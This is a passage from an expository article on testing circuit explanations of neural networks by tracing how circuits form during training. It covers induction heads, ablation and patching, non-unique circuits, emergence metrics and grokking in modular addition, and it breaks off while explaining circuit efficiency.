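# Validating circuit explanations of neural networks by tracing how they form in training

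## What a circuit explanation claims and how training history could test it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what computation a neural network performs by studying its parts. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network does its task well, but nobody writes down the resulting procedure. Researchers therefore look for circuits, which are subsets of the network's components and connections that they claim carry out a particular behaviour, such as completing a repeated phrase. Most of this work is static analysis, which studies one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights, usually the last) without considering the training that produced it. Developmental analysis follows how the network's internals change during training. A circuit found in the finished model should have developed during training, and how it developed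 can provide further evidence that the explanation is right.

### The induction circuit

The best-studied circuit in language models is found in transformers, the architecture that nearly all language models use. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each position, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector, compares it with the key vectors at that position and every earlier one, and converts the match scores into weights that sum to one. It then brings in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. A head attends to a position when it gives that position a large weight. Most transformers also have MLP layers, which transform the information at each position without moving it to another.

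In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed small attention-only transformers. In the two-layer models, they found pairs of heads that complete repeated sequences. For example, the model might have to predict the sixth token in the sequence A B C A B, where the letters can stand for any tokens.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. Position 3 now holds "C, preceded by B", and position 5 holds "B, preceded by A".
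2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 5 forms its query from the current token, B. Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so the query matches positions that B precedes. Position 3 is the only one.
3. The induction head attends to position 3 and copies the token it finds there, which raises the model's score for C as the next token.

The key at each position carries information about the token before it. The attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ therefore contains a term $t_i^\top W\, t_{j-1}$, where $t_i$ is a vector that identifies the token at position $i$ and $W$ is a matrix built from the weights of both heads. If $W$ makes this term large for identical tokens, the score is high when the token just before $j$ matches the token at $i$. A single attention layer cannot do this, because a first-layer head computes its score only from the tokens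 at $i$ and $j$.

In larger models the algebra becomes unwieldy, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined an induction head by what it does on a random sequence of tokens that repeats. It must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must make that token more likely (copying). Random tokens matter here because a head that had merely learned which words tend to go together would get no help from them. The usual measure of the first property is the prefix-matching score. In its simplest form, for a block of $n$ random tokens that appears twice,

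$$\mathrm{PM}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A^{h}_{i,\;i-n+1}$$

where $A^{h}_{i,j}$ is the weight that head $h$ places on position $j$ from position $i$. Position $i-n$ holds the earlier copy of the current token, and $i-n+1$ is the position after it. The score runs from 0 to 1, and researchers average it over several random sequences. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Meta's Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, with a few as high as 0.98.

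The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends, but not what it does with the information there. Olsson and colleagues examined a head in a 40-layer model that helps translate between languages, and it has a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. A rising prefix-matching score is therefore good evidence that a head has developed the attention pattern of an induction head, but not that it copies the tokens it attends to.

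### Static tests and what they leave open

Ablation, the oldest test, removes or neutralises a component to see what the model can no longer do. Olsson and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured the effect on in-context learning, which they define as the difference between the model's loss early and late in a passage. In small attention-only models, nearly all of that difference came from the induction heads. For small models with MLP layers, they say the same evidence only suggests that induction heads play a primary role. Removing a head can also shift a later layer's inputs away from those it normally receives, and so disrupt behaviour in which the head had no meaningful part.

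Activation patching is a gentler method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs of the model. The clean run processes the original prompt and stores every internal activation. The corrupt run processes an altered prompt that lacks the relevant signal. The patched run repeats one of these with a single component's activation swapped in from the other. For the sequence above, the corrupt prompt could be A D C A B, in which the last B has no earlier copy. If an experimenter inserts the previous-token head's output at position 3 from the clean run into the corrupt run, the induction head should again be able to match the last B, and the prediction of C should recover. That would show the head's signal is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse swap, from corrupt into clean, tests whether the signal is necessary.

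These tests deal with one component at a time. To judge a whole circuit, researchers neutralise everything outside it and measure how much of the full model's behaviour remains, which is called faithfulness. The result depends heavily on which connections are kept. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the discovery method rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

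A circuit can also pass a test while its description is partly wrong. Olsson and colleagues published a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, who replaced the attention patterns of heads in a two-layer model with idealised ones. An exact "attend to the previous token" pattern recovered 99% of the increase in loss caused by ablating the previous-token head. For the induction head, the standard rule recovered about 65%. Allowing the head to match two preceding tokens as well as one recovered another 10%, so the three steps above are a simplification even in a two-layer model, where the circuit is cleanest.

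The more serious difficulty is that several explanations can pass at once. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). The network was small enough to try every possible circuit, and 85 reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each of these had, on average, about 536 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched each algorithm's steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Across many such networks, none had exactly one valid circuit interpretation, and bigger networks had more. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one.

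*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing outside toy networks, in GPT-2, on a standard test called indirect object identification. Given "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom sent a letter to", the model should give "Anna" a higher probability than "Tom". The method finds one circuit, then searches again with a penalty for reusing its connections. It produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500, that both did the task with 100% accuracy when everything else was set to zero. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of their union. Twenty searches gave twenty good circuits, which together used 7,382 connections but had only 11 in common. Without the penalty, twenty runs from different random starting points still had only 20 connections in common.

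The researchers cut those 11 down to a circuit of three connections that still scored 86.7% by itself. Removing any one of the three from the full model barely changed its accuracy, but removing any two dropped it to about 31%, well below the 50% expected by chance. Ablating one connection at a time would therefore have made all three look unimportant.

There is some reason to doubt that each of these circuits is a mechanism in its own right. When Chen and colleagues switched off only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. So the second circuit can do the task alone, but most of it, together with the rest of the network, could not. Either the 96 connections the circuits share matter more than their number suggests, or a circuit that can do the task in isolation need not be the one that performs it in the intact model.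 The search criterion also matters, since the circuits overlapped much more when the researchers used a different discovery method and required its circuits to match GPT-2's whole output distribution, not just choose the right name.

Makou and colleagues also found non-unique circuits but drew the opposite conclusion, that the circuits represent one computation. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a copying task much like the one the induction circuit performs, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits differed in their connections, but a core that most of them shared recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest, and activations from one frequency condition could stand in for those from another. Jingcheng Niu is an author of both papers, and what should count as the same mechanism remains an open question. On either reading,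 a list of connections is a poor way to identify a mechanism, and a claim about which heads do what, and in what order, is more likely to be true of the model.

Stricter static standards would help. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) requires a proposed algorithm to match the network at every intermediate step and also cumulatively from the input onwards, since small errors in separate steps can compound. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic option of no longer requiring uniqueness and accepting any explanation that predicts and controls the behaviour. To choose between candidates, they point to validation by several complementary criteria. How a circuit formed could be one such criterion, because it provides evidence that none of the static tests use.

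### How a mechanism works and how it came to exist

It is not obvious that training history should count as evidence for or against a circuit explanation. The philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished two kinds of causal explanation, which *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022) illustrates with a disease. An etiological explanation cites the causes that led to the disease, such as the patient catching a virus. A constitutive explanation describes the underlying mechanism by which the virus produces the disease. A circuit explanation is constitutive because it describes what the weights do now, and two networks with identical weights contain identical circuits however they were trained. An account of how training built the circuit is etiological, so it could be right even if the circuit explanation is wrong, and vice versa.

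The constitutive claim that a circuit produces a behaviour is only indirectly linked to training history. If the claim is true, the behaviour still cannot come from that circuit before the circuit exists. The claim therefore predicts something about training history, given some assumptions about what else was happening in the network at the time. If a prediction fails, either the claim or one of the assumptions is wrong.

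Naomi Saphra, who studies the training of language models, has made this argument the longest. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she compared researchers who look only at finished models to naturalists before Darwin, who explained each trait by a plausible purpose. Evolution leaves some traits that have lost their function, like the human tailbone, and others that were only ever side effects. She argues that training does the same, and that it is hard to tell such features from working parts by looking only at the finished model. Her standard example is neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single class, which looked essential but turned out to be left over from early training.

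In the blog post *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra argues that using ablation to separate a finished model's working parts from its leftovers can mislead in both directions. Some attention heads in BERT-style models track grammatical relations, and earlier work had shown that removing them does more damage than removing other heads. But the model may have used those heads early in training and later found a better method. If the rest of the network had adapted to their presence by then, removing them would do harm even though they no longer contribute. Conversely, a part can look dispensable in the finished model even though the model needed it to reach that state, as webbing for gliding may come before wings.

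Her modest 2023 proposal was that researchers should repeat whatever analysis they run on the final checkpoint on several earlier ones. She added that observing training cannot settle causal questions, which require experiments, and that some simple claims can be tested without any training history. The hypothetical about BERT shows why the first caveat matters. A head that training has made obsolete also arose together with the behaviour. Later checkpoints, where the behaviour keeps improving without the head, would show that it is obsolete.

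Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), who include Saphra, turn the proposal into a programme for the field in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. They describe a model as a snapshot of a process and would measure understanding by three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting a property before training ends, redirecting training that is going wrong, and designing training that reliably yields the property. They object that most circuit studies look at a single model and often a single checkpoint. They cite induction heads as a success, and conclude that when a link between structure and behaviour holds throughout training and across settings, "we can be confident in the link."

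That last step is a little quick, because two things can rise together in every run when a third drives both. Biderman and colleagues also cite later work in which models come to rely less on induction heads as they memorise tasks in their weights. They answer several opposing views, including that networks are too complex for useful theory and that engineering gets by without it. Their best counterexample is the scaling law, which predicts a model's loss from its size and training budget, but no comparable law exists for circuits. Still, the idea of interpreting models through their training has moved towards the mainstream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, includes a section on learning dynamics as an interpretability tool, though Saphra and Biderman are among the survey's authors.

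### What a circuit claim predicts about training

Someone who holds that the induction circuit produces copying from context is committed to at least five expectations about how the model trained.

1. Timing. The circuit and the behaviour should arise in the same stretch of training. As Saphra told Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), a structure responsible for a function should appear along with it. Prefix-matching scores should climb as the model gets better at repeated random text. If the model copied well long before any head scored highly, something else was doing the copying.
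2. Order. No part should work before the parts it depends on. The induction head has nothing to match until an earlier head has written down the previous token. The two may strengthen together, so the claim rules out only one sequence, a working induction head with no previous-token head behind it. That sequence would be informative, because Elhage and colleagues mention a second algorithm, open to models that store position information in the residual stream, which yields the same behaviour by other means.
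3. Dependence on parts. Ablating the previous-token head should cost the model little copying ability at checkpoints before the circuit forms and a great deal afterwards. A network that cannot build one of the parts should not acquire the full behaviour. One-layer transformers fit this: Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in them and not much in-context learning.
4. Response to intervention. A change to training that makes the circuit easier to form should bring the behaviour forward, and one that blocks the circuit should delay or prevent it. If the behaviour turns up on schedule without the circuit, the model did not need that circuit to learn it.
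5. Dependence on particular data. Gradient descent builds what lowers the loss, so the circuit should owe its existence to text in which earlier passages recur. Tom Lieberum, in a comment printed with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, reported that models learned induction easily on synthetic data with a context of only four tokens, and suggested that what matters is how useful induction is on the data at hand. Researchers can test this by retraining on altered data, or can estimate the answer with influence functions, which approximate the effect of giving one training example slightly more weight.

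These tests vary a good deal in how much they prove. Timing is the easiest to check, but it is also the easiest to satisfy by accident, since many things change at once early in training. Interventions give stronger evidence, but a change that blocks a circuit usually disturbs something else. All five test a mechanism at the level of heads and their roles. Two of the low-overlap circuits that Chen and colleagues found could form in the same thousand steps, from the same text, and pass every test equally well.

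### The public checkpoint suites

All of this requires saved checkpoints. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an experimenter can log every weight, activation and gradient, which is more than researchers in most sciences can hope for. In practice, though, researchers depend on what others chose to save.

The most widely used collection is Pythia, which Stella Biderman and colleagues at the non-profit group EleutherAI released in 2023. It contains language models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints for each. All models trained on the same version of the training set received the same text in the same order, so researchers can look up which text a model was trained on between any two checkpoints. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, also comes with intermediate checkpoints, training data and code.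 MultiBERTs contains 25 models that share a design but differ in their random seed, so researchers can check whether a finding is due to the training method or specific to one run.

The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely a circuit's formation can be timed. Pythia's checkpoints are dense in the first 512 steps, but after step 1,000 they come every thousand steps, or about two billion tokens. If a circuit forms entirely between two checkpoints, the order in which its parts formed is lost. Olsson and colleagues had 200 snapshots of each small model but only 14 or 15 of each large one, and they say this makes the large models' curves harder to judge. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that even companies that give some access to a model's internals rarely share intermediate checkpoints, and that a second training run of a large model is rarer still.

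## Whether a circuit appears when its behaviour appears

The best-known evidence on timing concerns induction heads. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, including twelve small ones with one to six layers (half of them attention-only) and six larger ones with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. At each snapshot they measured every head's prefix-matching score. They also tracked their measure of in-context learning, the token-loss difference:

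$$D = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Here $L_k$ is the model's average loss on the $k$-th token of a passage. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, in units called nats. Later tokens are easier to predict because there is more text to go on, so $D$ is normally positive, and a higher $D$ means that the model gains more from the context. (Olsson and colleagues subtract in both orders in different parts of their paper, so in some places more in-context learning appears as a lower number.)

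In models with more than one layer, $D$ stayed below 0.15 nats at first, rose between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. For the large models, this rise took only 1–2% of training.

Prefix-matching scores jumped in the same window. The training loss also fell faster for a short stretch there, leaving a small bump in a curve that otherwise flattens steadily. The loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, so a bump visible in it must come from a change that affects a lot of text. One-layer models, which have no induction heads, had no bump.

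Olsson and colleagues also examined which predictions changed in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. During the window, the model got better at finishing the word "Dursleys", which occurs several times. It got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and the model now predicted it again. An induction head would cause this mistake, but a general improvement in the model would not. This is a better kind of evidence than the timing, although it comes from a single passage and the researchers call it anecdotal.

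### Why a shared window is weak evidence

Much else changed in those few billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues plotted the models' predictions on 10,000 tokens in two dimensions as training progressed, and each model's path turned sharply during this period. The loss fell faster in large models than in small ones before the period, and faster in small models afterwards. Any structure that formed at that time would pass the timing test as well as induction heads do. The researchers' main alternative explanation is that the model first learns to use the output of one layer in another during this period. That would make induction heads possible, as well as many other mechanisms that combine several heads, and these might account for part of the gain. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, still described the link between induction heads and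 the change in the loss as an "interesting coincidence".

Having many models adds less evidence than it might seem to, because each was trained only once, and all the models that shared a dataset saw the same text in the same order. Their agreement could therefore be partly due to the text. Olsson and colleagues partly addressed this possibility by training some small models on books alone, and the change happened in the same way.

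They also say that no scheduled change in the training settings coincides with the window. This is less clear for the small models. The paper's technical details put the small models' transition at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, earlier than the headline figure, and the learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens. The schedule may therefore have affected when the change happened, but it cannot be the whole cause, since one-layer models had the same schedule and no bump.

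The large models' snapshots are also too far apart to show whether the heads or the behaviour came first. The small models have a snapshot every 50 million tokens, which gives about 40 across their transition, but the large models have one only each time the number of steps doubles. For most of the large models, the relevant snapshots fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, and only the middle one is inside the window. At that spacing, a change that took two billion tokens looks the same as one that took a hundred million. Pythia has the same problem, because only its checkpoint at step 2,000 would fall inside the window if its models changed over the same range of tokens.

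The token-loss difference is also a rough measure of in-context learning. After the transition, it is about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage in the first ten tokens, and the subtraction cancels that part out. The loss at position 50 also keeps falling during training. The model may need new mechanisms to keep the difference at 0.4 nats as that loss falls, so a flat curve does not show that the old mechanism still produces the difference.

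The score can rise when the model gets worse. In small attention-only models, removing most of the heads that were not induction heads raised the score, probably because a model that is bad at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context. Olsson and colleagues therefore trust their account of the transition more than any claim about what produces in-context learning at the end of training.

### Whether the jump comes from the metric

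A more basic objection is that the jump may not be real. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many sudden gains in ability come from how researchers score the model. Suppose a task counts as solved only if all $L$ tokens of the answer are right, and the model gets each token right with probability $p$. If the errors are independent, then

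$$\text{exact match} \approx p^{L}$$

For an answer of ten tokens, a steady improvement in $p$ looks like this:

| Accuracy per token | Exact match on ten tokens | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 1 |

Per-token accuracy rises in four equal steps, but about 70% of the gain in exact match comes in the last step. A small test makes this mismatch worse, because a model in the first row would probably score zero on 100 questions and appear unable to do the task at all.

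Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors are not really independent, but the formula fits their results. When they scored whole answers to arithmetic problems, larger GPT-3 models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly, but the improvement was smooth when they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs. They also found that more than 92% of the abilities earlier work had reported as emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, appeared under two metrics. These were exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks if the right option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise.

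Their claim is about models of different sizes, not one model at different points in training. But the same arithmetic applies if $p$ rises with training steps, which matters when testing a circuit by its timing. A circuit could improve steadily from early in training while exact match stays near zero. The circuit and the behaviour would then seem to appear at different times even though they had developed together.

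The objection mostly does not apply to the induction bump. The token-loss difference is an average of log losses and has no threshold. The prefix-matching score is an average of attention weights, so it is also continuous, but it can rise quickly even if the scores behind those weights grow at a constant rate. Suppose one position out of 100 has a pre-softmax score of $s$ and the rest have zero. That position receives $e^s/(e^s+99)$ of the attention, so a steady rise in $s$ from 2 to 6 takes its share from 7% to 80%. The change is real, because the head does bring in far more information from that position, but whether it counts as abrupt depends on which quantity one plots.

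Continuous metrics can also mislead. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* replaces the multiple-choice grade with a smooth measure, the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities (lower is better). *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that this score can improve a lot when the model has learned nothing about the questions. With four options and correct answers spread evenly across them, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option scores 1.5. One that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, though neither can tell the right answer from the wrong ones. A smooth curve may therefore reflect changes in how the model guesses, with the ability itself appearing later. The 2024 paper argues that abilities do emerge, even under continuous metrics, once the pre-training loss falls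 below a certain level.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracks several continuous statistics of a model's language during training, such as word length and vocabulary, and reports that they shift together. This makes the shift less likely to be an artefact of scoring, but these statistics do not identify the mechanism behind it.

The most useful reply also looks inside the model. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. They tracked the probability of the correct next token on tasks such as repeating a string and indirect object identification. This probability stayed very low and then jumped between consecutive checkpoints, at different times in different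 seeds. The jump came earlier on average in larger models, and in some of the smallest models the probability never rose enough to solve the string task.

To find out what had changed, they took the checkpoint just before the jump and gave its heads the attention patterns from the checkpoint just after it. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the gain. On the string task, two of these heads had attended almost evenly before the jump and showed the familiar previous-token and copying patterns after it, and the model needed both heads.

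This is better evidence than a single shared window. If the attention patterns and the ability arrive together in two seeds, but at a different time in each, the training schedule is a much less plausible explanation. Part of the match is built in, though, since Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads because patching them helped on that same prompt. Pythia's checkpoints also limit how precisely the jump can be timed. It could have taken up to a thousand steps, and its estimated date is the midpoint between two checkpoints.

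Barez and colleagues conclude in their survey that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps, and that it is still unclear which of the others involve a change in mechanism.

### Jumps inside a smooth loss curve

The loss is smooth for most of training. If abilities do arrive suddenly, this is probably because the loss averages many small jumps that happen at different times. Barez and colleagues describe an analysis of learning curves for a million held-out tokens across five training runs, in which the loss on individual tokens rose or fell suddenly at points that recurred from run to run.

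Baherwani and colleagues give a case where the jumps can be matched to parts of the network. They trained a one-layer transformer to compute 16 outputs, each depending on three of 16 input bits, and the total loss fell in steps. They examined one step closely and found that it came from a single output and coincided with two heads switching from near-uniform attention to the bits that mattered for that output. With 16 outputs, the steps are still visible in the total loss, but a language model learns far too many things for each one to produce a visible step.

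Looking at one example at a time is not always enough, because a single prediction can depend on several skills. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore split the loss in a second way, by direction in weight space. Their method, POLCA, starts from the fact that the change in loss on an example $x$ between two checkpoints is approximately

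$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle \,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

where $\theta_t$ is the vector of all the weights at checkpoint $t$ and each $b$ is a direction in which they can move. The first factor is how steeply the loss on $x$ changes along $b$, and the second is how far training moved the weights that way. The full method adds a correction for curvature, and takes as its directions those along which the loss curves most sharply at successive checkpoints. For each direction, it then groups the examples whose loss changed at similar times.

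The main test used a three-layer model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. When the researchers grouped predictions by their ordinary loss curves, they recovered the position of each digit, since the model learns some positions before others, but not the skill of carrying a 1 from the column to the right. In the best group for carrying, only 51% of the predictions involved a carry, compared with 97% in POLCA's best group. About 35% of the POLCA groups, but none of the ordinary groups, had their sharpest change after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat.

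POLCA found a skill without prior labels that was not visible in the loss curve, which is impressive, but the comparison somewhat favours it. POLCA makes a separate set of groups for every direction, so it has more chances to produce a good one. It also drops every prediction whose loss rose along a given direction, on average nearly half of them. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups matched grammatical constructions such as appositive noun phrases, but the researchers decided on those labels partly by hand. A group of examples with similar histories is not a circuit, though it suggests where to look for one. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the addition model every 20 steps, fifty times as often as Pythia's later checkpoints were saved, which they say may not be feasible for large models.

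Hidden jumps support the view that circuits form abruptly, but they make timing a weaker test of any particular circuit. If some part of the network is always changing suddenly, the appearance of any behaviour will coincide with some internal change. A match in timing is stronger evidence when the behaviour is narrow, such as copying random tokens, and when researchers choose the head and the measure before they look at the curves.

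### Circuits that form before the behaviour

In some models, most of the internal change happens while performance stays the same. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters on invented biographies. Each person had a name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They measured the model's loss on the attributes in sentence templates it had not seen for that person, so memorising the wording would not help.

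The model learned in three phases. It first learned how common each attribute value was overall. Its loss then stayed on a plateau, at the level an ideal model would reach using only these frequencies. After the plateau, it began to learn who was born where. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

Earlier work on fact recall suggests what the model needs to build:

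1. Attention in the first layer gathers the parts of a name at its last token.
2. MLP layers use the full name to look up what the model has stored about that person.
3. Attention in the last layer moves the relevant fact to the position where the model must predict it.

Until the third part exists, the model has trouble learning the facts. Training corrects the weights by passing errors back along the connections that produced a prediction. If the model is not attending to the name, little of the error reaches the place where the fact should be stored. Zucchet and colleagues therefore proposed that the plateau is the time the model takes to build the attention circuit.

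They tested this by training a new model from scratch while forcing it to use attention patterns saved at some point in an earlier model's training. The new model learned faster when the patterns came from later in the plateau, and it had no plateau when they came from after the plateau. Patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained model, apparently because at that stage the model attends to the words that give the type of attribute and too little to the name.

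Useful attention patterns formed while the loss was flat, but it is less certain that they belong to the circuit described above. Attention from the attribute to the name rose during the plateau, as expected, but the researchers describe that part of the analysis as "purely correlational", and it doesn't cover what the heads do with the information they collect. The objection about metrics is weak here, because the attribute loss is continuous and still showed no progress. Grokking, in which a small model starts to generalise long after memorising its training data, is another case of internal change before visible improvement.

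These results mean that the timing prediction needs some care. The recall circuit formed before the behaviour because the model also needed the facts themselves, which were not yet stored in the MLP layers. In the Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues studied, attention seems to have come last. The earlier checkpoint could do the task as soon as it received the right attention patterns, so the rest of the network must have been more or less ready. In both cases the behaviour appeared only once the slowest part had formed. A jump in performance that coincides with a change in some head is therefore evidence that the head was the missing part, but it is little evidence about when the other parts formed, which may have been much earlier. A head that forms before the behaviour is also consistent with a circuit explanation, as long as something else the behaviour needs was still missing.

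## Small models whose algorithm is known

Researchers can sometimes write down the whole algorithm of a small network trained on arithmetic as a formula, whereas in a language model they can usually say which heads matter for a behaviour and roughly what those heads do. A formula for the trained network gives them exact quantities to track back through training, so these networks are useful for testing how much developmental evidence can prove.

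Most of this work concerns grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right, with no change to the data or training settings. Power and colleagues first reported this in 2022, in two-layer transformers trained on small algorithmic tasks. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) cites several later cases in other kinds of network, which count against some researchers' suspicion that the transformer architecture was responsible.

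### Modular addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, meaning it subtracts 113 from any total of 113 or more, so 60 + 70 gives 17. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Each training step used the whole training set, so one step is one epoch (a full pass through the data). They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so weights stay large only if they keep lowering the loss. The network soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on the test pairs until about epoch 10,000, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

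The finished network works with angles. For a whole number $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and place each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $\varphi_a = w_k a$. Adding 113 to $a$ moves it around the circle a whole number of times and back to the same point, so the angles take care of the subtraction. The algorithm has three steps:

1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a vector, supplies $\cos\varphi_a$ and $\sin\varphi_a$, and the same for $b$.
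2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values and combine the products to add the angles:

$$\cos(\varphi_a+\varphi_b) = \cos\varphi_a\cos\varphi_b - \sin\varphi_a\sin\varphi_b$$
$$\sin(\varphi_a+\varphi_b) = \sin\varphi_a\cos\varphi_b + \cos\varphi_a\sin\varphi_b$$

3. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights compute

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(\varphi_a+\varphi_b)\cos\varphi_c + \sin(\varphi_a+\varphi_b)\sin\varphi_c$$

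and add up the results for a few values of $k$.

The cosine on the left is exactly 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other answer, but with a single frequency many wrong answers come very close. This network used five, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Three of them are enough to show why it needs several. For 60 + 70, they score the correct answer and two wrong ones as follows:

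| Answer $c$ | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=52$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 9 | 1.00 | −0.99 | −0.42 | −0.41 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | −0.65 | 1.30 |

At $k=14$, a difference of 8 is almost exactly one full turn, so this frequency barely distinguishes 17 from 9 or 1. The second frequency rules out 9, and the third counts against 1.

The trained network provides unusually good evidence for this algorithm. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's logits, the scores it gives each answer before converting them to probabilities. When the researchers deleted everything else from the logits, the test loss fell by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. When they deleted the five frequencies instead, the network did no better than guessing. Four more networks with different random seeds used the same algorithm with three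 or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed.

### Following the circuit back through training

A progress measure is a quantity computed from a model's internals that tracks a mechanism while it forms. The term comes from earlier work on sparse parities, a task in which the answer depends on only a few of the input bits. Nanda and colleagues derived two such measures from the finished algorithm:

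- Restricted loss is the loss that remains after deleting everything from the logits except the waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies (and a constant). It falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task alone.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only those key frequencies. It rises as the network loses its other ways of getting the training pairs right.

They computed both throughout training and divided the run into three phases:

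| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The circuit had therefore been forming for about 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped. The loss fell suddenly when weight decay removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the circuit's answers on new pairs. The other four networks went through the same phases. All of them finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

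Two other accounts of training would have produced different curves. Beren Millidge had suggested that training wanders at random among solutions that fit the training data until it finds one that generalises. In that case, the restricted loss should have stayed flat until just before the jump. If the network instead built the circuit alongside its memorised answers and left those intact until cleanup, the excluded loss would have stayed low until epoch 9,400, because the memorised answers would still have worked for the training pairs without the circuit. The excluded loss rose much earlier, so the network was already relying on the circuit for pairs it had once memorised, even though its training loss hardly changed.

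The researchers also trained a network without weight decay. It never generalised, and its excluded loss never rose. This control shows that excluded loss does not rise simply because training continues.

### Why memorisation loses

Nanda and colleagues suggested that weight decay favours the circuit because it can fit the training data with smaller weights than memorisation needs. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, developed this idea into a theory that makes new predictions. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Training minimises

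$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\theta$ is the vector of all the weights and $\alpha$ is the strength of weight decay. Once the network gets every training pair right, it can still lower the first term by making its logits larger, but larger weights raise the second. If two circuits both fit the training data, training can therefore reduce the total by shifting weight to the more efficient one.

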